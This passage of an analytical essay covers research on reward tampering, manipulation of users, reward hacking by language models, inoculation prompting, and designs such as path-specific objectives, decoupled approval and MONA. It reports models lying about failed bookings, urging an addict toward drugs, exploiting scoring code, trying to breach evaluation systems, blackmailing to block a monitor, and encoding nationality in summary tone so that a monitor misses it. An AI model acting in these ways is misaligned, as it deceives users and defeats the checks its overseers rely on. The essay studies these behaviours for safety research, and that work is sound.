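In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained language models by reinforcement learning on feedback from simulated users, in settings that included therapy conversations and travel bookings. The models reliably learned to manipulate and deceive users. For example, a model would tell a user that a booking had gone through when it had failed, or encourage a user struggling with addiction to take drugs.

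The researchers also made only 2% of the simulated users vulnerable to such tactics. The models learned to recognise and manipulate these users while behaving well with everyone else. The average effect on users would be small, and a safety test on typical users would probably miss the manipulation. Averages can hide discrimination in a similar way.

The researchers tried mixing in further safety training and using other language models to filter out problematic answers during training. Both remedies helped in some settings and backfired in others, sometimes by producing subtler manipulation. A model could still earn more reward by influencing its users' judgement with either remedy in place.

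Because the users were simulated, the experiment doesn't tell us how often real people would reward such behaviour. A case involving real users came in April 2025, when OpenAI withdrew an update to its GPT-4o model that had made ChatGPT excessively flattering. The company explained that it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and that this and other changes had probably weakened the reward signal that kept flattery in check. Flattery is milder than telling an addict to take drugs, and it isn't always manipulative. But it seems to have reached the reward by the same path:

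- answer → user's feelings → rating → reward

### Covert and open persuasion

*Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) is the most direct comparison of hidden and open influence by chatbots. The researchers randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups. The first spent eight weeks with a chatbot that covertly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the topic came up naturally. The second used an ordinary chatbot. The third used the ordinary chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation.

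Eight weeks of covert argument moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, and the single open conversation moved it by 0.36, more than ten times as much. These effects are equivalent to 1 and 21 percentage points on a yes-or-no question about the policy.

Covert persuasion may be weak mainly because it has so few opportunities. The covert chatbot had to wait for the topic to come up, whereas the open conversation was devoted to persuasion. The two groups therefore probably differed in how much argument they heard as well as in whether they knew its purpose, so the result doesn't show that hiding an attempt to persuade makes it less effective. The disclosure experiment separates these two factors better, and in it chatbots persuaded people more when people didn't know the purpose.

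The effect on a few people could also have been larger than the average of 1 point. The covert chatbot followed a fixed instruction to argue against each participant's view. Nobody had trained it to find the people who were easiest to influence, whereas the models in the simulated-feedback experiment learned to do so.

The effect of open persuasion may not last, either. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), a conversation with an AI moved people's attitudes by 12.9 points immediately afterwards, but by 1.9 points when the researchers contacted them again in September 2026. The studies used different issues and measures, so we can't compare the numbers exactly. But the lasting effects of one open conversation and eight weeks of covert argument may differ by much less than 21 and 1 do.

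Suppose, though, that open persuasion does have the larger effect. What a path account implies then depends on which path it forbids. If it forbids hidden influence, the covert chatbot breaks the rule and the open one doesn't, regardless of the size of their effects. We reason the same way about discrimination when we object to an employer who lets race change a few decisions, even if differences in experience change many more.

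The safety papers use a different criterion. Farquhar and colleagues want to remove a system's incentive to change political beliefs by any route. If someone trained the two chatbots to change opinions, both would have that incentive, and the open one would succeed far more often. An account that forbids hidden paths therefore condemns only the less effective chatbot, while one that forbids paths through political beliefs condemns both and gives more reason to worry about the open one.

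A ban on hidden paths protects how people form their opinions, but it would allow a company to shift an election as long as its chatbots were open about what they were doing. A ban on all paths through political beliefs protects the opinions themselves from being targeted, but it would also stop a chatbot from openly arguing with someone who had asked for an argument.

Velez and colleagues point out that a chatbot can't force anyone into an openly persuasive conversation. They conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracy, because these experiments assign people to such conversations. The ability to refuse is a reason to treat the open route more leniently, but people can't refuse something they don't know they will be given. Someone who agrees to hear arguments for a conspiracy theory has not agreed to hear invented evidence, and the model that was free to lie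 persuaded people in a conversation they had knowingly joined.

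## Reward tampering: paths through the process that produces the reward

A chatbot that flatters its users can get better ratings without giving better answers. Other systems could also get more reward without doing their task better, but without affecting anybody's mind, by changing the code or sensors that produce the reward. In their tampering paper, Everitt and colleagues distinguish the intended reward, which measures how well the agent does the task its designers had in mind, from the observed reward, which is the number the agent receives. An ordinary agent maximises only the observed reward.

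The observed reward comes from a reward function, usually a computer program, and from the information that reaches it. An agent can therefore tamper in two ways:

- reward function tampering changes the program, or the feedback that updates it
- input tampering changes the information, so that the program scores a false picture of the world

A self-driving car would be tampering with its inputs if it found a bug that made its GPS receiver report that it had arrived, and then stopped driving.

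An agent can game a flawed reward without doing either. Rogero (2026), in *The State of Reward Hacking in AI*, repeats a well-known example in which a boat in a racing game circled to collect bonus items instead of finishing the race. The scoring program worked and had accurate information, but the designers had given points for the wrong thing. But Everitt and colleagues count input tampering as a kind of gaming, so the line between gaming and tampering isn't sharp. In one case near that line, a simulated claw hovered in front of a ball, which made a human observer think it had grabbed the ball.

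### Rocks and diamonds

In Everitt and colleagues' running example, an agent moves around a small grid and pushes rocks and diamonds. Its designers want diamonds in the goal area and no rocks. At each step the agent receives

observed reward = d × (diamonds in the goal area) + r × (rocks in the goal area)

where d and r are each either 1 or −1. The designers intend d = 1 and r = −1, but the program starts with the values the wrong way round. If the agent visits the user's square, the user corrects both values. Two other squares let the agent flip d or r itself.

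The board has one diamond and two rocks, and we can assume that all three fit in the goal area. An ordinary agent that has learned how the grid works will do the following:

1. It walks around the user, so d stays at −1 and r at 1.
2. It steps on the square that flips d, so both values are now 1.
3. It pushes everything into the goal area and earns 1 + 2 = 3 at every later step.

The table compares this agent with one that does the task as intended, and with one that only avoids the user.

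| What the agent does | d | r | In the goal area | Observed reward | Intended reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Visits the user, gathers the diamond** | 1 | −1 | 1 diamond | 1 | 1 |
| **Avoids the user, gathers rocks** | −1 | 1 | 2 rocks | 2 | −2 |
| **Flips d, gathers everything** | 1 | 1 | 1 diamond, 2 rocks | 3 | −1 |

Flipping d takes time, but the extra reward soon makes up for the delay. Over 100 steps, the first agent would earn a reward of about 90 if it needed 10 steps to prepare, and the third would earn about 210 if it needed 30. A visit to the user wouldn't prevent the tampering either, because the agent could flip r afterwards.

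The agent in the second row changes nothing in the program. Everitt and colleagues still count this as tampering, because the designers relied on the agent passing the user and getting corrected. This agent scores lower on the intended reward than the agent that flips d.

Two paths lead from the agent's actions to its reward:

- action → rocks and diamonds → reward
- action → reward function → reward

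The designers want the agent to earn reward only through the first. But a standard description of the grid doesn't distinguish the flipping squares from any other floor. Everitt and colleagues point out that we can't tell whether an agent has tampered until someone specifies which part of the world counts as the reward function and what the agent is supposed to leave alone. In this grid, the designers require that the agent not walk around the user or step on the flipping squares.

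### Cutting the path through the reward function

Designers could try to isolate or encrypt the reward function. Everitt and colleagues expect sufficiently capable agents to find ways around most such defences, so they look for designs under which an agent would gain nothing by tampering.

In one design, which Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed in 2007, the agent imagines possible futures and scores them all with its current reward function. This removes the arrow from later versions of the reward function to the reward that the agent maximises. The agent can't change the current version, because that version exists before it acts.

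A longer path may remain, however. Suppose the agent takes into account that its later actions will follow whatever reward function it has by then:

- action → later reward function → later action → rocks and diamonds → reward

An agent that currently values rocks avoids the user, as the second row of the table shows, because it would stop gathering rocks if the user corrected it. This design is meant to prevent tampering, but it produces the worst result of the three.

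In another version, the agent plans as if its current reward function would govern all its later actions. In the agent's plans, this removes the arrow from the later reward function to the later action. In the grid, the agent passes the user on its way to the rocks, gets corrected and gathers the diamond. But it has no reason to seek correction, so if the user stood in a far corner, it might go on gathering rocks. It can also waste effort by pushing rocks into the goal area and then pushing them out again after a correction. This version lets users replace a bad reward function, while the first protects a good one from accidents.

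Both versions assume that the reward function affects the world only through the agent's actions. If other people could inspect the reward function, the agent might gain by changing it to convince them that the agent would cooperate. The first version also assumes that the reward function carries no information about how the world works. Otherwise the agent might change the function to learn something from the user's reaction.

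A different approach is to have the agent learn a reward that it can't influence. The agent treats what its users want as an unknown fact and their feedback as evidence about it. Its reward depends on that fact, and no arrow runs from its actions to the fact. It can still gain by getting better evidence, so in the grid it goes straight to the user. Designers usually want this, but an agent could also get better evidence by forcefully interrogating its user, as Everitt and colleagues note. Designers also have to specify how feedback relates to what users want, because the agent never observes the intended reward and so can't learn the relation from data. If they specify it wrongly, the agent may dismiss a real correction as uninformative.

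A variant avoids that problem by using the reward function that would have resulted if the agent had followed a fixed, harmless policy, such as walking to the user and staying there. The agent gains no reward from flipping d, because that doesn't change what would have happened under the harmless policy. This baseline resembles "the person they would have become without the system" in the manipulation examples. It has a similar drawback, because the agent may ignore a correction that users make in response to something that wouldn't have happened under the harmless policy.

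### Rewarding beliefs instead of appearances

These designs protect the reward function but not the information that reaches it. In another version of the grid, the agent and its reward function see only four squares, and the agent can stick pictures of diamonds to its own camera. With four pictures in place, it can look towards the goal area and earn up to 4, although the board has only one diamond. The path is now:

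- action → camera → image → reward

Bill Hibbard suggested in 2012 that the reward should depend on what the agent believes about the world. This removes the arrow from the image to the reward. The agent also uses these beliefs to plan, so it needs them to be accurate. If it remembers sticking a picture to its camera, it doesn't believe there is a diamond behind the picture, so it gets no reward.

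This works only if the reward function reads the agent's beliefs correctly. Suppose the agent stores 90% confidence that a diamond is in the goal area as (0.9, 0.1), but after more training stores the same confidence as (0.1, 0.9). A reward function that still reads the first number would now encourage the opposite behaviour. Everitt and colleagues therefore have the agent plan with its current model of the world and ignore later changes to that model, as in the second version of Schmidhuber's design. The agent could still exploit a reward function that misread some of its beliefs. Its observations must also sometimes reveal whether it has done the task, or nothing would make its beliefs track this.

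Another proposal keeps every arrow in place. A reward function with access to everything the agent has seen and done could reward only the right sequence of actions, which in this grid is to take one step up, then go right, then stop. The path through the camera remains, but the agent gets no reward for using it. Designers can therefore remove the incentive to tamper without blocking a path. This approach is rarely practical, though, because designers who already knew the right sequence could program it directly.

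All these designs enforce a lenient ban. They remove the incentive to tamper but don't rule out accidental damage to the reward channel, and they don't help if the designers chose the wrong reward. Everitt and colleagues analysed the designs theoretically and said that turning them into practical algorithms was an important next step. Decoupled approval and MONA are practical training methods with a similar aim.

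### When a person is part of the channel

The learning designs assume that the agent's actions don't affect what its users want. This is false for Bob, because a recommender can turn him into a conspiracy theorist. A diagram without an arrow from the recommender's posts to Bob's preferences would show no incentive to change them, but it would leave out the effect the posts can have on him.

Everitt and colleagues use the term feedback tampering for influence on the feedback that trains or updates a reward function, such as avoiding the user in the grid. If the feedback consists of people's ratings, a single act can be both manipulation and tampering. The models that Williams and colleagues trained did both when they reported that a failed booking had succeeded, which misled the user and raised the rating.

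Removing each possible complaint in turn can help show whether such an act involves one wrong or two. Suppose the company that trains a booking assistant wants high ratings by any means and knows how the assistant gets them. The ratings measure exactly what the company wants, so it can't complain of tampering, but the assistant still misleads the user. Now suppose a user asks a chatbot for flattery, enjoys it knowingly and rates the answers highly. This is hard to call manipulation. But if the developer meant the ratings to measure accuracy, they no longer do, and the developer has been training the chatbot on bad data.

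Either complaint can be true without the other, which suggests that the original act involved two wrongs. Other acts can involve only one of them. The chatbot that covertly argued about economic policy followed a fixed instruction and had no reward to raise, and an agent that edits stored ratings doesn't influence anyone's judgement.

A defender of the single-wrong view could reply that both complaints concern the corruption of a judgement that someone relies on. The user relies on it to decide what to believe, and the developer relies on it to decide which answers to reinforce. This fits the booking case well, where the corruption happens along one path. But it doesn't fit the agent that flips d, unless we count a number in a program as a judgement. So the overlap supports the weaker claim that one path can lead to two wrongs, possibly to different people.

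### What current language models do

In 2021, Everitt and colleagues wrote that most reinforcement learning agents weren't capable of serious tampering. Language models that write and run code are now capable of it, partly because they can often access the tests that score their work.

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, saw increasingly clear cases in early 2025. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) describes models from several developers that exploited bugs in scoring code or subverted the set-up of a task. When asked, the models disavowed such strategies and showed that they knew users didn't want them. METR also tried adding instructions to a task, and Rogero reproduces the results:

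| Added instruction | Attempts with reward hacking |
|---|---|
| None | 80% |
| Use only methods the designer likely intended | 95% |
| Do not cheat | 80% |
| Do not reward hack | 70% |
| Take no shortcuts, because the work will help Alzheimer's research | 70% |

Some of the differences may be noise, but none of the instructions came close to stopping the behaviour.

A year later, METR (2026) detected a higher rate of cheating in OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had tested with the same agent software. The cheating made the model's abilities hard to measure. METR estimates how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. According to eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol's Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules*, the estimate was 11.3 hours if cheating counted as failure and over 270 hours if it counted as success. In its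 own report on the model, quoted by R&D World, OpenAI also acknowledged cases of "cheating on tasks and fabricating research results".

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) looked for cheating in its tests of hacking ability, where models may attack only certain targets. In *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, it reports that every model it examined sometimes tried to cheat, with no clear trend as models became more capable. In one test that a configuration error had made impossible, a model ran code on an outside service to try to get into AISI's own evaluation systems. When asked about their cheating afterwards, models described it as wrong less than half the time. AISI thinks some models may have misunderstood what was allowed.

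Rates elsewhere vary widely. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) found exploits in 13.9% of runs by DeepSeek-R1-Zero and in none by Claude Sonnet 4.5 or Claude Opus 4.5. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) found reward hacking in all three commercial coding agents it tested, though the rate fell over time among Anthropic's reasoning models. But a later Anthropic model, Claude Opus 4.6, attempted reward hacking in about 80% of its runs on an early version of a METR benchmark, according to Rogero. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) makes this less surprising. It tested models on 21 text games and found that a model's tendency to hack in one setting did not predict its behaviour in another, so a rate of zero on one benchmark is weak evidence about the next.

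These figures also don't measure how common tampering is, because "cheating" and "reward hacking" cover much more than tampering. In a test by the software company Cursor, which Rogero describes, an AI auditor judged that 63% of Claude Opus 4.8 Max's successful solutions had retrieved a known answer instead of deriving one. Looking up an answer doesn't tamper with the scoring program or its information.

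*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) measures another kind of gaming. Coding agents are given one set of tests, and a second, hidden set combines the same features in realistic ways. All the leading agents did about as well as possible on the visible tests but worse on the hidden ones, and the gap was larger for smaller models. An agent can produce this gap without changing any test. If it rewrites the tests, or makes the scoring program report success without checking anything, it has tampered. Gaming and tampering are different paths in the causal graph, but most published rates combine them.

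Some evidence suggests that training can teach a model to pursue the observed reward at the expense of the intended one. OpenAI and Apollo Research gave OpenAI's o3 model different beliefs about what its users and its grader preferred. Rogero reports that when these preferences conflicted, o3 strongly favoured the grader's, and this tendency grew as training went on.

### Telling a model that an exploit is acceptable

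In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic told a model about several ways to cheat on coding tasks, either in its instructions or through invented documents in its training data. They then trained it by reinforcement learning on tasks where the cheating worked. As the model learned to cheat, it also began to misbehave in ways nobody had rewarded. It reasoned about harmful goals, cooperated with malicious people, pretended to share its developers' aims and sabotaged research on AI safety. Further training on human feedback removed the misbehaviour from casual chats but not from more complex tasks.

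One remedy, called inoculation prompting, was to tell the model during training that the cheating was acceptable. The model still learned to cheat, but this no longer led to the other misbehaviour. According to *Shallow Beliefs* (Jose and Stastny, 2026), inoculation prompting was the most reliable remedy the researchers tried.

Jose and Stastny repeated the experiment with an open model, Llama-3.3-70B. They used 103 coding problems with deliberately incorrect tests, so that correct solutions failed and cheating ones passed. They then averaged ten measures of misbehaviour, including how often the model used blackmail to prevent the installation of a monitoring system and how often it framed a colleague for breaking the law. Models that learned to cheat without permission scored between 0.25 and 0.36. Models that learned to cheat with the sentence "Reward hacking is considered aligned behavior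 in this case" in their training instructions scored lower, very close to models that had never learned to cheat. Jose and Stastny mention that an earlier replication on other models found no measurable benefit, so the effect may depend on the model or the training.

With or without the added sentence, the models learned to exploit the same path from their code, through the tests, to their reward, so the path can't explain why the misbehaviour spread in one case and not the other. This doesn't settle the moral question, since the experiment measured how the models behaved, not whether they wronged anyone. But models learn from human writing, in which people who cheat without permission probably tend to do other bad things. If that explains the result, it reflects a common view that permission affects what people can infer about someone from their cheating.

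### Permission or expectation

It isn't clear, though, that the instruction works *because* it gives permission. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) trained models on narrow kinds of bad behaviour, such as writing insecure code, that normally make a model misbehave more widely. Adding "You are a malicious, evil assistant" to the instructions during training prevented most of the wider misbehaviour, even though that sentence doesn't permit anything.

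The technique also works on traits with no moral significance. Tan and colleagues trained a model on answers written in Spanish and in capital letters. When the training instructions included "You always speak in Spanish", the model later answered in English but still often used capitals. They suggest that the instruction makes the trait less surprising, so training changes the model's general behaviour less.

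A second paper called *Inoculation Prompting* supports this. In it, Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) trained models on solutions that passed only the test they were given, using prompts that asked for such solutions. When later given ordinary instructions, these models cheated less than models trained without the request. In general, requests that produced more of the bad behaviour before training did more to prevent it afterwards, with correlations of 0.57 to 0.90 in four of the five cases tested. In an experiment on sycophancy, "Behave as if the above solution is correct" worked much better than "Respond as if the above solution is correct", although both give the same permission.

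Jose and Stastny also tried to convince a model in advance that cheating was acceptable, by training it on about 56,000 invented documents that described reward hacking as a useful way for developers to find flaws. The model came to express this view and held to it more than the original model did when challenged in debate. But after it learned to cheat, it scored 0.37 to 0.55 for misbehaviour, higher than models that had never seen the documents.

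On the present evidence, what the model has been led to expect is a better explanation than permission. Permission could explain this result, since reading that cheating is generally acceptable is different from being told by the person in charge that you may do it now. But it doesn't explain why calling the model evil also works.

The protection is also incomplete. Dubiński and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, found that some harmless instructions brought the wider misbehaviour back in models trained on insecure code with inoculation prompting. Inoculation also made two of the six models that Wichers and colleagues tested more likely to misbehave when asked to.

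Permission has a clearer role in the definition of tampering. For Everitt and colleagues, an agent tampers with its reward function only if it breaks a condition that the designers were relying on. Suppose the designers of the grid tell the agent that it may step on the flipping squares. If it then visits the user, flips r and gathers everything, it changes the reward function, and the intended reward still falls to −1. But it hasn't tampered, because it has broken no condition. The permission changes whether the act counts as tampering without changing any arrow. A defender of the path account can rightly say that the path is no longer forbidden. But the two cases differ only in what the designers allowed, so the path alone can't be what makes tampering wrong.

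## Training a system to ignore its influence along a forbidden path

The separate click model and most of the designs against tampering are meant to keep a system from gaining by influencing something it should leave alone. Farquhar and colleagues turned this aim into a general training method, which they call a path-specific objective. If one method could remove manipulation, tampering and discrimination, that would be good evidence for the shared-test reading.

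The designers first separate out the delicate state, which is anything hard to write a reward for and easy to damage deliberately. It can include political opinions, reward code, things the designers don't trust themselves to describe, and things the system's role requires it to disregard. A judge, for example, may have to apply the law as it stands and ignore the political consequences.

Write U for the system's total reward, Z for the course the delicate state takes, a for an action the system is considering and a₀ for a baseline action. The two kinds of training then maximise the expected value of different quantities:

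- ordinary objective: U(a, Z(a))
- path-specific objective: U(a, Z(a₀))

The path-specific objective rewards the system for what action a would achieve if the delicate state Z went as it would have under a₀. Subtracting U(a₀, Z(a₀)) gives Pearl's direct effect. That term is the same whichever action the system takes, so leaving it out doesn't change which action is best. A control incentive on Z is an indirect effect through Z, so a system rewarded only for the direct effect has no such incentive. If the system will act again later, the calculation also needs a policy for its later actions, and Farquhar and colleagues use the policy the system currently expects to follow.

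There are three ways to choose the baseline:

- A policy baseline simulates what would happen to the delicate state if the system followed some trusted policy.
- A state baseline uses a rule for how the delicate state usually changes by itself.
- A fixed-state baseline assumes that the delicate state stays as it is now.

Farquhar and colleagues consider the policy baseline the most principled, but it requires a good simulation of the whole system. The other two are rougher substitutes. No baseline should depend, even indirectly, on the action the system is choosing, because the system could then gain by influencing the baseline.

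### Pushing someone into a river

In the paper's main example, an agent tries to reach an ice cream before it melts. A person blocks the short route, which runs beside a river. The person's position is the delicate state.

| Action | Person on the path | Person in the river |
|---|---|---|
| **Take the long way** | 1, and the task ends | 1, and the task ends |
| **Take the short way** | nothing happens | 10, and the task ends |
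| **Push the person** | 0, and the person falls in | nothing happens |

An ordinary agent pushes the person into the river and takes the short way, earning 10. Suppose we instead train an agent on a path-specific objective with a fixed-state baseline. We calculate its reward as if the person stays on the path whatever the agent does, so pushing the person and taking the short way earns nothing. The long way earns 1, so the agent takes it.

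If the person has already fallen in when the agent decides, the baseline has the person in the river. The short way then earns 10, so the agent takes it. It would do the same after knocking the person in by accident, which sometimes happens in a version where each move has a 10% chance of being random. The ban is lenient because it lets the agent take advantage of the person's fall, though the agent has no reason to cause one. The agent also has no reason to help the person out, because its reward doesn't depend on that.

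The designers could instead have penalized pushing. Any penalty above 9 points would make it score lower than taking the long way, and Farquhar and colleagues mention a penalty of 11. Choosing a penalty is easy when everyone agrees that pushing people into rivers is bad, but it is much harder to decide how many points a recommender should lose for changing someone's political opinions, or which changes should count.

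Rewarding the agent for keeping the delicate state unchanged would be a different remedy, and often a worse one. An agent rewarded for keeping the person on the path would have a reason to stop them from leaving. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) make the same point about preferences in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*. They prefer a system with no incentive to change people's preferences to one with an incentive to preserve them, because they don't want to prevent good arguments or evidence from changing people's minds.

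The choice of baseline matters even in this small example. If the person was about to step aside anyway, the agent would still take the long way round under the fixed-state baseline. A policy baseline that simulated the agent waiting would include the person's move, so the agent could earn the 10 without pushing anybody.

### Earlier remedies in the same form

The earlier proposals that Farquhar and colleagues recast as path-specific objectives use different baselines. Everitt and colleagues' click model and Schmidhuber's design both use a fixed-state baseline, and so make the same calculation. The click model scores posts by the user's original tastes to address manipulation, while Schmidhuber's design scores imagined futures with the current reward function to address tampering. Another proposal uses a policy baseline, which is the reward function that would have resulted from a harmless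 policy.

Decoupled approval is another policy baseline. In *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (2020), Uesato, Kumar and colleagues have the agent pick two actions independently from the same policy. The agent carries out one, asks a supervisor to score the other, and learns only from that score.

Suppose an honest action deserves a score of 1 and a tampering action deserves 0, but carrying out the tampering action adds 10 to whatever score the agent receives. In standard training, the agent gets 1 for honesty and 10 for tampering. Now suppose the agent is trained with decoupled approval and carries out each action half the time. Tampering then adds 10 to half of the scores, whichever action the agent asked about. Honesty averages 6 and tampering averages 5, so the agent learns to be honest.

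Uesato and colleagues tested this in a simulated 3D world where agents collect apples. The distance between two movable blocks records the agent's feedback, so an agent can tamper with it by moving a block.

| Training | Episodes with tampering | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|
| **Standard** | 78% | 1.0 |
| **Standard, with a penalty from a tampering detector** | 84% | 1.2 |
| **Approval of the action taken** | 18% and 26% | 13.4 and 9.5 |
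| **Decoupled approval** | 6% and 12% | 13.7 and 11.9 |
| **True rewards that the agent could not corrupt** | 6% | 14.8 |

Each pair of figures gives the results for two learning algorithms. An agent with nothing to gain from disturbing the blocks still did so in 6% of episodes, so the better decoupled agent probably disturbed them only by accident. The agent trained with a detector learned to move both blocks a little at a time, which the detector often missed. Most of the improvement came from training on approval one step at a time, and decoupling then removed about half or more of the remaining tampering.

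The proof that decoupled approval works assumes that tampering adds the same amount to every score. Uesato and colleagues begin their paper with an assistant that makes its user easier to satisfy. The assumption holds if the user only becomes more generous with ratings, but it generally fails if the user's tastes change. For example, when Bob becomes a conspiracy theorist, his rating of conspiracy theories rises from −100 to 100 and his rating of doing nothing falls from 10 to −100. If the system shows him conspiracy theories half the time and chooses which option to ask about independently of what it shows him, his ratings average 0 for conspiracy theories and −45 for doing nothing, so the system learns to show him more conspiracy theories.

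A fixed-state baseline handles Bob correctly because it scores both options by his original preferences. But to use this baseline, the designers would need a model of those preferences, whereas decoupled approval needs only his ratings. So the same objective covers manipulation and tampering, but a practical approximation of it can work for one and fail for the other.

### Recommenders that change their users

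Context swapping, the last of these earlier proposals, comes from Krueger and colleagues. They simulated a news service in which people become more interested in the topics they see and visit more often if they like the recommendations. The recommender learns only to predict the next click, so it shouldn't learn to change its users for later gain.

Krueger and colleagues then added population-based training, a common technique that trains many copies of a system in parallel and periodically replaces the worst with copies of the best. The selection now favored recommenders whose users had become predictable. Accuracy improved faster, but users' interests also changed faster and further. The measure of success was still accuracy, so the designers could have introduced this incentive without noticing.

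Context swapping moves each recommender to a different group of users at every step, so a recommender that makes its users more predictable passes the benefit to whichever recommender gets them next. This worked well in two simple tests. In one, an agent plays a prisoner's dilemma against its own previous move, so it can gain later by cooperating now, although the designers want it to consider only the present. Context swapping brought cooperation down to near its normal level in most versions of this test. It did not work well in the news simulation. Farquhar and colleagues explain that each recommender eventually returns to users it has already influenced, so swapping weakens the incentive to influence them but doesn't remove it. The groups of users also become less alike, so they stop being a good baseline for one another.

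Farquhar and colleagues tried path-specific objectives in the same simulation, with 10 types of user, 10 types of article and 20 recommenders. They treated users' interests, but not their loyalty, as delicate, because a service may reasonably earn loyalty by being good. When selecting the best recommenders, they counted the clicks users would have given with their baseline interests.

They ran the simulation with 100 random seeds. All three baselines slowed the drift in interests by similar amounts, and the policy baseline did slightly better than the others. Accuracy hardly changed, loyalty changed as fast as before, and training took less than 15% longer. Context swapping slowed the drift at first but led to more of it in the end.

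None of the methods stopped the drift. Even random recommendations caused some, because people in this simulation become more interested in whatever they see. Accurate recommendations caused more drift, because they kept showing people the same topics.

### Stability

Removing an incentive is therefore enough for safety only if the delicate state is also what Farquhar and colleagues call stable, meaning that side effects are unlikely to do harm. They compare a stable but delicate state to a puzzle box, which opens easily if you press the right spots but stays shut if you fumble with it or even use it as a mallet.

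Users' interests in the simulation are not stable in this sense. A real user's opinions are not stable either if the posts that interest them most today would also radicalise them. Suppose a moderate user would click on 6 polarising posts but only 5 balanced ones. A recommender trained on a path-specific objective would choose the polarising posts because they suit the user's present tastes. The user would then become polarised, even though the objective doesn't reward that change.

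One example is enough to show that a state is unstable, but Farquhar and colleagues don't know how to prove that one is stable. They think it may be reasonable to assume stability for reward code that designers can isolate from the rest of the system, and they suggest that political beliefs may be fairly stable too, since people already withstand influence from many directions. I find this less convincing for a recommender that chooses most of what someone reads. An agent's actions elsewhere don't change a program on an isolated machine, but each post a user reads can change their tastes. The same training could make a system safe from reward tampering without protecting its users from manipulation.

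Farquhar and colleagues point out that the earlier proposals also depend on stability but don't acknowledge it. Their experiments are an early test of the idea, run in a simulation whose rules they knew. With real users, designers would have to estimate the baseline.

### Removing the future from the reward

*MONA*, which also has Farquhar as its first author, avoids this problem by cutting the path through everything that happens later. The name stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". At each step, the agent maximises only

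reward now + approval

where approval is an overseer's estimate of how useful the action will be later. The overseer must make this estimate without seeing what the action leads to. The agent can still learn to act with the future in mind, but only in ways that make sense to the overseer. Designers don't have to list the delicate states or simulate a baseline.

The paper describes three experiments, each comparing MONA with ordinary reinforcement learning on the same rewards. In the first, a language model writes ten tests for a programming problem and then writes code to pass them. It earns reward for tests that are correct, even if they are too easy. With ordinary training, the model learned to exploit this. When asked to write a function that sorts a list, it wrote the same test ten times, using a list already in order, and then wrote a function that returned the list unchanged. The model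 trained with MONA scored lower on its own tests but wrote better code, as measured by tests it hadn't seen.

The second experiment, Camera Dropbox, takes place on a small grid. The agent is meant to push one box into a hole, and a camera ends the task when it detects a box going in. If the agent first blocks the camera with a box, it can push in both boxes and collect two rewards. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) takes the rates for ordinary training and perfect approval from the results released with the original paper. It adds a version in which approval comes from a model trained to recognise intended behaviour and cheating.

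| Training | Cheats | Does the task as intended |
|---|---|---|
| **Ordinary** | 91.5% | 7.7% |
| **MONA with perfect approval** | 0.0% | 99.9% |
| **MONA with learned approval** | 0.0% | 11.9% |

The zero in the last row is weak evidence of safety, because the agent rarely manages to do anything and so may be unable to cheat. Heath trained it for 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original experiment, and most of his results come from single runs. Longer training might improve the agent or bring the cheating back. Perfect approval is also unrealistic, since it comes from a policy that already solves the task correctly.

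MONA does not remove incentives within a single step. A chatbot can still earn approval by flattering the person rating its current answer, or by persuading an overseer that a bad action is good. The method therefore protects against tampering that takes several steps, and against slowly changing a user to earn more reward later, but not against manipulation in one message. It also rules out good plans that the overseer can't understand. The paper's example is a move by the Go program AlphaGo that experts thought was a mistake but that proved brilliant. For this reason, and because the risks were still limited, the researchers did not recommend MONA for the systems of early 2025.

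### A loan decision with a hidden message

The remaining experiment is about discrimination as well as reward hacking. A language model reads a loan application that includes the applicant's nationality. It writes a summary, and a monitor penalises any mention of nationality. The model then sees only the summary and accepts or rejects the application.

In the invented data, the correct decision is always to lend to Welsh applicants and refuse English ones, so nationality predicts it perfectly. Cash flow predicts it 70% of the time. A correct decision earns 1 and a wrong one loses 1, so the best average score without using nationality is 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4.

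Ordinary training produced a nearly perfect score, although the monitor found almost nothing to penalise. The model had learned to convey nationality through the tone of its summaries:

- nationality → tone of summary → decision

Given two applications that differed only in nationality, the model trained without MONA described the English applicant's finances more negatively. When the researchers switched only the nationalities, its score fell sharply. The model trained with MONA scored about 0.4 with or without the switch.

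Here a safety method, MONA, stopped nationality from influencing a decision, which is what a fairness researcher would want. But it did so in combination with a fairness remedy, since the designers had already tried to withhold nationality from the second step. Ordinary training gave the model an incentive to pass nationality on to that step, and MONA removed the incentive. If the model had decided directly from the original application, with the same reward for correct decisions, that reward would have strongly encouraged it to use nationality even under MONA.

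MONA also didn't make the outcomes equal. A model that bases its decisions on cash flow in these data accepts 70% of Welsh applicants and 30% of English ones. The researchers generated the data without any influence of nationality on cash flow, so nationality doesn't cause this gap. In real data, nationality might influence cash flow, and someone would have to decide whether that causal path was fair.

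In a variation, the researchers had a copy of the model from before this training make the decision, and used the result as the approval for the summary. The model again learned to convey nationality through tone, because this influenced the copy's decision. Approval now depended on the decision the summary led to, so training again rewarded influence along the forbidden path. Path-specific objectives fail in the same way if the baseline depends on the system's action.

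### Correcting the input and correcting the reward

Fair prediction methods usually withhold an input or correct it. The admissions model isn't given the high school, while the insurer subtracts the part of a driver's liking for red cars that comes from race. Correcting an input resembles using a path-specific objective, because both replace a variable's actual value with the value it would have had under a baseline. But the insurer corrects the input to each decision, whereas Farquhar and colleagues correct the reward the system receives in training. The ice-cream agent still observes where the person really is, which it needs to detect that the short way is clear after a fall.

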